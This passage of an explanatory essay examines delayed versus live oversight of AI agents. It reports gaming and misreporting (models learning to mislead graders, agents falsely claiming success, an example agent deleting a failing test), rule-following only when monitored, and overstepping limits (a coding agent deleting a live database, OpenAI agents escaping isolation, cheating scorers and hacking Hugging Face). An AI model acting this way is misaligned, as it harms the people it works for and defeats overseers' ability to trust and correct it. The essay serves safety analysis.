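In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The graders, 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests. The graders earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model had produced each output.

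| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely increased the share of correct outputs, but the story model became better at inventing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and could be wrong yet pass every test a grader thought of. Graders spent slightly longer on its programs than on the earlier model's, so carelessness doesn't explain their extra mistakes. They never spoke with the models, so the finished outputs alone must have misled them.

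However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious faults in the training (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 87 percent of examples. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one of the two story set-ups and switched to a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared.

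Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two set-ups, although they found that the code for the programming set-up also cut off about a third of the task descriptions. They accept that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people. The original experiment therefore remains good evidence that finished work can fool people who check it in a few minutes, but poor evidence of how much well-run RLHF worsens the problem.

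A later experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent. On political questions, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric and vague "weasel words". This shows that ratings and misleading language can rise together, but it doesn't show that the language caused the higher ratings.

### What agents leave out of their reports

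*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared their final reports with records of which files the agents had opened. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4 percent of those runs, its report claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

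The test was lenient, because a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. Smyth and colleagues didn't try to establish whether the agents meant to mislead.

False or unsupported claims are also common in everyday work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents and found at least one such claim in 37 percent of them.

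Even an accurate report leaves out most of what happened. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 real coding sessions and found that agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Someone who read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the action log, so a grader who relies on it has to take most of the run on trust, however long they wait before reading.

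### Choosing who grades and what they know

A stored record lets a developer choose who grades the work, how many graders to use, what they know about its author and the order in which they see it. Each choice removes a different source of error.

The first precaution, which Kenton and colleagues suggested but did not test, is to use a grader who didn't deal with the agent. Ratings can discourage manipulation only if the raters haven't been manipulated themselves. In a proper test, the person who worked with the agent and a newcomer would grade the same output.

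The closest evidence concerns AI graders. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, Claude Code claimed success at the end of 82 percent of its failed runs, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did so in 71 percent. On a subset of the tasks, a fresh AI judge saw only the final images that the agent had already received, and recognised 70 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 81 percent of Codex's. The judge was new to the run and didn't have the agent's account of it, so it's unclear which of these helped.

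Hiding the author's identity stops a grader from favouring a model because of its reputation. It doesn't stop the text itself from misleading the grader. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, false approvals rose even though graders didn't know which model they were judging. Concealment can also fail. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026), a study of coding agents' reports, hid the labels showing the conditions under which each report was written, but reviewers could still recognise a report that followed a template.

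AI graders may also recognise which model wrote an output from its style. According to earlier research cited in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), language models can identify their own writing, and those that do so more reliably also favour it more. A developer can reduce this risk by using a grader from a different model family.

Showing outputs in random order prevents one agent from always benefiting from a favourable position. Research cited by Park and Choi found that AI judges have such position biases. Randomising the order spreads the bias evenly across many comparisons, but the bias can still affect an individual verdict. Randomising also doesn't make a misleading summary any less misleading.

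Using several graders who don't consult one another can cancel out individual mistakes. *Software Delegation Contracts* took the median score of three AI reviewers, and this limited the effect of the errors that individual reviewers made. However, a majority vote helps only if most graders are usually right. If p is the chance that each grader approves a wrong output, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of three approve it is

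3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each grader approved 29.6 percent of wrong outputs, the rate for programs before training in Wen's experiment, the panel would approve 21 percent. If each approved 65.1 percent, the rate for one set of story questions after training, the panel would approve 72 percent, which is worse than a single grader.

Real graders' mistakes aren't independent, because the same trick can work on many people. In Wen's three set-ups, between 71 and 90 percent of graders made more errors after the model's training. A company would therefore gain more from three graders who check different things than from three who read the same summary. For the invoicing software, one could read the code, another inspect the log and the third test the page.

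### Checking the result instead of the account

Park and Choi tested whether a better judge can make up for missing information about the real result. Their agent edited a website's sign-up pages to attract more users. A simulator that the agent couldn't reach counted how many imaginary visitors signed up after each change. The researchers compared three ways of deciding which changes to keep, with three runs for each. The agent made six changes in each run.

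| What decided whether to keep a change | Unhelpful changes kept | Helpful changes rejected | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 100% | 0% | 76.7 |
| A stronger AI model that read the files and changes | 40% | 37.5% | 86.7 |
| The simulated number of sign-ups | 0% | 0% | 113.0 |

All the runs started from about 33 sign-ups. The agent claimed that all 54 of its changes were improvements, but 56 percent of them made no difference or reduced sign-ups. In one case, the AI judge approved a smarter page header and a list of benefits as a clean, helpful change, but sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become too heavy.

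The same judge didn't wrongly approve any work in a second task, where it could check the requirements in the files, such as whether the sign-up process had exactly three steps. This suggests that its mistakes in the first task came from not knowing how visitors would react, and that reading more carefully wouldn't have prevented them.

This was a small pilot, and the researchers wrote the rules that the simulated visitors followed. The zeros in the bottom row are true by definition, because that arrangement kept a change only if sign-ups rose. The sign-up count was also an imperfect measure of success. Removing email verification raised the count, but the AI judge had rejected that change because it would bring in unverified accounts. Measuring a change's effects protects a grader from an agent's misleading description only if the measurement captures what the company wants.

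Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined a larger set of runs, 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In the airline and retail tasks, 45 to 48 percent of failures ended with the agent falsely claiming success, for example by reporting a refund that didn't exist in the database. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3 percent. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone can check them, but Advani warns that the telecom tasks may have differed in other ways.

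AI judges that read the conversations were poor at detecting these false claims. Even in the best setup, they rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one only 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Confident wording tended to persuade the judges that the agent had finished. Telling them exactly what the task required did not solve the problem.

Those judges were older models, such as GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a list of common kinds of false claim and had it compare each claim in a work report with the log. It scored 93 percent on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports. It scored about 80 percent when asked simply to find any unfaithful claims.

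A log is better evidence than a summary, but it may not show what happened outside the system. For example, it can record that an agent sent a refund request without showing whether the customer received the money.

### Agents that learn what graders like

If the score feeds into training, an agent graded after its run has ended still has an incentive to manipulate the grader, as it does with the approver under MONA. This holds even if the agent doesn't know who will read its work or when.

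Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a system trained to predict what software tools will return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. But such tricks don't work on every grader. In another experiment they cite, persuasive replies that ignored the task won less than 1 percent of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4.

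Changing what the score depends on can reduce the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct rather than for satisfying the imperfect graders, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. Developers still have to protect the scoring system, since agents may attack it directly. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation.

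### Behaviour that depends on signs of oversight

A grader may also read an accurate record of behaviour that the agent shows only when it expects someone to check. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Training Natural Schemers* by giving a model similar tasks with and without signs of monitoring, and measuring how much more often it followed company rules when the signs were present.

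The researchers first built a model whose goal was to help as many people as possible and which treated rules as a means to that end. They then trained it to follow rules that limited its help to users, such as a rule to recommend an expensive plan to someone who needed a cheap one. Every training task contained signs of monitoring, so a model that always followed the rules would earn the same reward as one that followed them only when watched.

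Before this training, the model followed the rules 1 to 18 percentage points more often under monitoring, depending on the type of task. Afterwards, the average gap was between 43 and 95 points. The gap also appeared in types of task the model hadn't trained on.

In two of the three types of task, a control model without the added goals showed no such behaviour after the same training, and in the third it showed only some. Reward training alone therefore doesn't explain the result. All three types of task involved much the same conflict between helping a user and following a rule.

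Mitrani Hadida and colleagues read the model's choices directly from each task's results, so the gap doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Their explanation for the gap is less certain. They used AI classifiers to decide whether the model was following rules because of the monitoring, and they haven't yet validated these classifiers against human labels.

Delaying grading lets a company choose which runs to grade after they have finished, much as Wei Dai suggested for selecting training cases. If the company records all its agents' ordinary work and grades a random sample, the graded runs need not look different from the rest. Delay won't hide an obvious test, or a notice that someone will review the run later. An agent could still recognize a specially built evaluation, for example from an invoicing system with no real customers.

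### One summary, three readers

Suppose the invoicing agent can't get a test for an old invoice format to pass, so it deletes the test. It then writes in its summary, "All tests pass. Removed an obsolete test during cleanup."

A supervisor working with the agent at five in the afternoon asks why the test was obsolete. The agent replies that customers no longer use that format. This sounds reasonable, so the supervisor approves the change.

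Another grader reads only the summary the next morning. The agent can't answer questions or press for approval, and the grader has plenty of time to think. But the summary gives no sign that anybody still uses the old format, and its claim that all tests pass is true. The grader may feel uneasy about the word "cleanup", but has nothing to check it against and approves the change too.

A third grader also starts the next morning but reruns the original tests, using a copy that the agent couldn't alter. The agent's version no longer contains the failing test. In the original tests, it fails on an old invoice, so the grader rejects the change without deciding whether the summary was honest. If the original tests hadn't covered the old format, this grader would probably have missed the fault too.

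A live supervisor can use the same kind of evidence. Yang and colleagues describe a real conversation in which an agent reported that it had fixed some missing database tables. The user restarted the server and saw the same errors. The agent did not discover that its code was throwing away every instruction for creating the tables until the user challenged it. The supervisor in the invoicing example could likewise have found the failure by running the original tests at five o'clock, before the agent had finished explaining it away.

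## Harm that happens before the review

The risk of delaying inspection depends on what the agent can do outside its own workspace before anyone looks. If an agent deletes a test and submits a bad invoicing change, a grader who reruns the original tests the next morning can still keep the change out of the software, as long as nobody merged it overnight. If the agent deletes customers' invoices instead, the grader can only find out what was lost.

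### A live database deleted in nine seconds

In late April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, founder Jeremy Crane said a single instruction to the hosting company, Railway, removed the database and the backups stored with it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

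In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of how an AI agent deleted data without being asked to. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, the agent found and used an access key on the user's computer that gave it access to everything in the user's account. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used an older route that deleted data immediately.

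Someone reading the agent's work an hour later could not have prevented the deletion, and neither could someone watching live, unless the agent had to wait for their approval. PocketOS recovered because copies of the data survived. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway at first seemed unable to restore the data but later did. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disasters.

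Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the 48-hour undo window now covers the route the agent used. This helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes an archive of old invoices at six on Friday evening and the developer returns at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours have passed. The window therefore has to be longer than the longest gap between reviews plus the time it takes to respond.

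### A simple model of waiting

Suppose a harmful action costs a company L immediately and d for every further hour until someone stops the damage. Reviews take place every T hours, and the company needs r hours to respond once a review finds the problem. If the action is equally likely to happen at any moment between reviews, it waits half an interval on average, so the mean loss is

L + d(T/2 + r)

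The table uses an immediate loss of $10,000, further damage of $1,000 an hour and a response time of one hour.

| Arrangement | Calculation, in thousands of dollars | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Daily review | 10 + 1 × (12 + 1) | $23,000 |
| Hourly review | 10 + 1 × (0.5 + 1) | $11,500 |
| Daily review, with a hold that prevents the immediate loss | 0 + 1 × (12 + 1) | $13,000 |
| Daily review, with an automated check that blocks 80% of cases | 0.2 × 23 | $4,600 |
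| Daily review, with both the hold and the check | 0.2 × 13 | $2,600 |

More frequent reviews can't bring the loss below $11,000, because they don't affect the immediate loss or the response time. An automated check that blocks harmful actions before they happen avoids both. Combined with daily review, it leads to a lower mean loss than hourly review alone if it blocks more than half of the cases. If people refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, human approval of every step would help much less, and the mean loss with daily review would be about $19,900.

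In the model, harm occurs at a random time, but an agent that works overnight usually starts when the developer goes home. If it does harm at six in the evening and the review is at nine in the morning, the loss is $26,000. An agent that could choose when to do harm would do it just after a review and cause a loss of $35,000.

The model also assumes that every review finds the problem. If each daily review had only a 50% chance of finding it, the damage would continue for one extra day on average, and the mean loss would rise from $23,000 to $47,000. The model further assumes that damage accumulates at a constant rate, but it can speed up, because an intruder who gets into one computer can often use it to reach others.

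### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well agents can exploit security flaws in software. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

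OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report.

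Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already found the answers by cheating, but thought the automated scorer would also check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check methods, so the break-in didn't help them.

The dates below come from OpenAI and from Wijk and colleagues.

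| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used a message board and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity |
| June 27 | Probed OpenAI's research network | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | Staff rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
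| July 8 | Set up a new message board | |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 |
| July 13–19 | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in |
| July 19–20 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated an alert, began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

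Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to July 9 and counts about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. On July 17 it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

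OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Activity fell sharply on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI reports that the agents had gone from controlling one part of a single server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. With daily reviews, the next review would have been 12 hours away on average, so a reviewer would often have arrived when the agents had nearly finished gaining that access.

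The model's response time, r, includes any time that people let an agent keep running after they notice a problem, as happened after the June alert. OpenAI's staff linked the suspicious activity to the right test more than a week before the break-in, but let the test continue. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. More frequent reviews would not have helped if the people reading the results had made the same decision.

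Having people watch the agents live would not have been practical either. The message board alone carried about nine messages or files a minute, day and night, and each agent also produced its own long record.

The incident is strong evidence that harm can result when people are unable to step in, but it provides little evidence about whether delay protects people from persuasion. In the cases Wijk and colleagues examined, agents that planned to falsify their records wanted to fool the automated scorer, not a person. Agents did pressure one another, though. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought its next step was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. Delaying human inspection does not prevent this kind of manipulation, because it happens among agents while they are running.

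### Records and questions after the event

A reviewer who inspects an agent's work later depends on the record, and an agent that runs for days has time to interfere with it. Wijk and colleagues found deliberately false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they studied. All of these entries were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out having missed subtler changes. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the researchers.

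Most of the transcripts were also missing some of the agent's activity, partly because the computers it was using had restarted. The investigators still believed they had slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, which was far too much for people to read. They had other agents read the transcripts, using about $400,000 worth of AI processing that OpenAI provided free. These AI readers made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summarised an agent's malicious code change, which had a harmless-sounding description, without making clear that it was malicious. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to check, it suggested that the first might have made the change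 sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change.

The investigators also couldn't question the main model. OpenAI had shut it down and locked it away after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant everyone had to rely on what the agents had written at the time. The transcripts included the agents' private reasoning, which is how the investigators learned that most of the agents wanted information about the scorer. The invoicing company should likewise record its agent's reasons as it works, because if the developer has to shut the agent down in the morning, they may not be able to ask why it deleted a table.

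### Effects on later runs

When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July, it happened to erase the messages on the agents' first message board. The day after testing resumed, the agents found another way to leave notes for one another. OpenAI had trained the main model while the first board existed, so the model may already have learned to look for such channels.

Training had also rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI later found that such behaviour became more common during the main model's training, and says that rewarding it may have contributed to the incident.

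A developer who finds a bad code change in the morning can throw it away. If training has already rewarded the run that produced it, the developer has to repair the model too. A company may therefore want to check suspicious runs before training on them and keep an earlier version of the model to return to. After the incident, OpenAI stopped training the main model and others derived from it, and postponed its largest planned training run.

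As in AISI's test, later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. On July 19, agents using another internal OpenAI model found files from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access. A company that clears shared storage between runs should first save a copy for investigators where later agents can't reach it.

### Acting at once and judging later

A company can divide oversight by how quickly each part has to happen. Automated checks act immediately, the system holds back any action that would be hard to undo, and people judge the work after the agent has stopped.

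Suppose the invoicing agent starts work on a copy of the software at six in the evening. It can edit files and run tests freely, because the developer can throw the copy away. At nine it tries to delete a table of old invoices from the live database. The database records the request but keeps the table until a person confirms. At ten the agent writes to customers about a billing error, and the email waits in an outbox. At eleven it tries a password that nobody gave it, and an automated check ends the run. In the morning, the developer finds a stopped agent, a list of held actions and a log that the agent couldn't edit.

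The agent can still attach a misleading reason to each held action, so the developer should look first at what the action would do.

Railway offers something similar. According to Abdelwahab, users can review a group of changes to a project together before any take effect, and Railway's own agent holds destructive operations for the user to check. Abdelwahab calls the principle "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The hold also has to apply wherever the effect happens, which in the PocketOS case was the database. Railway had put the hold on its website, which the agent bypassed.

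OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions whenever it trains or tests models with tools, if they are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Severe alerts go to on-call staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June the default was to continue, so the test went on when staff saw no need to stop it. AISI, which discovered its own agents' behaviour three days late, is also introducing real-time monitoring.

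OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its monitors to recognise the behaviour involved, so a new kind of attack would be a harder test.

Letting an on-call employee question the agent brings back live oversight, so a safer alert would show only the action and the log, without the agent's argument.

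### The cost in speed

Holding actions for review slows the work most when each action depends on the one before. If the invoicing agent has to change the live database, then move the customers' records, then delete the old copy, and each step waits for a morning review, the job takes three nights. The agent can sometimes avoid this delay by rehearsing all three steps on a test copy of the database and presenting them together for one review.

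False alarms add to the delay. If an automated check wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, and every flag ends the run, only about 37 percent of harmless runs of 1,000 actions will finish. The company can reduce this loss by blocking most suspicious actions individually and ending the run only for severe ones. OpenAI plans a similar range of responses, including automatic shutdown for serious cases.

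Whether a check is worth its false alarms depends on how often real harm occurs. In the example with daily review, the check reduces the mean loss per harmful action from $23,000 to $4,600. If one run in 100 contains such an action, the check saves an average of $184 per run. A company that loses more than this per run to false alarms would be better off with a more accurate check, or with no check on its least dangerous work.

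### Urgent work and misled checks

Delaying inspection works badly when waiting causes harm. Suppose the invoicing page is down, each hour costs $1,000, and the agent finishes a repair at a random time between daily reviews. Holding the repair until the next review costs $12,000 on average. The company could approve some emergency actions in advance, such as restoring yesterday's version of the page, if they are easy to reverse. For other emergencies, it needs someone on call. That person should confirm the emergency from the website's error reports, since an agent could falsely claim that a change is urgent to avoid the delay.

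Automated checks can also approve harmful requests. Railway's system confirmed that the key used for the PocketOS deletion was valid, then treated the request like any other. A check that uses an AI model to assess a request's purpose might have detected the danger, but the agent's explanation could mislead the model if it reads that too.

The 80 percent figure in the model doesn't show which cases get past the check. If the remaining 20 percent are three times as costly as the average, the mean loss with daily review is $13,800 instead of $4,600. Independent limits on what the agent can reach are useful because they don't depend on recognising a harmful action. If the PocketOS agent's key had opened only a test version of the database, the agent could not have deleted the live one.

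Some actions are also hard to hold for review because their outside effects aren't obvious. If an agent reads a customer's password and includes it in a request to an outside website, nobody can take the password back. The company has to prevent this by limiting which data the agent can read and which websites it can contact.

### The ability to intervene under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, not just inspect their outputs afterward. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

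Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it, but it doesn't require a person to approve every step. Holding loan decisions until a person has read them could meet these requirements, provided somebody can also stop the system while it runs. Letting the decisions take effect and reading a sample each month would be much harder to justify on its own.

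The law requires a hold for one type of system, which identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on the result until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, except in some police, border and asylum work.

None of these obligations applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules that include Article 14 apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover.

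An agent that repairs invoicing software would not normally count as high-risk. Article 14 would probably not have covered OpenAI's July tests either, even if it had been in force and the tests had taken place in Europe, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system's release.
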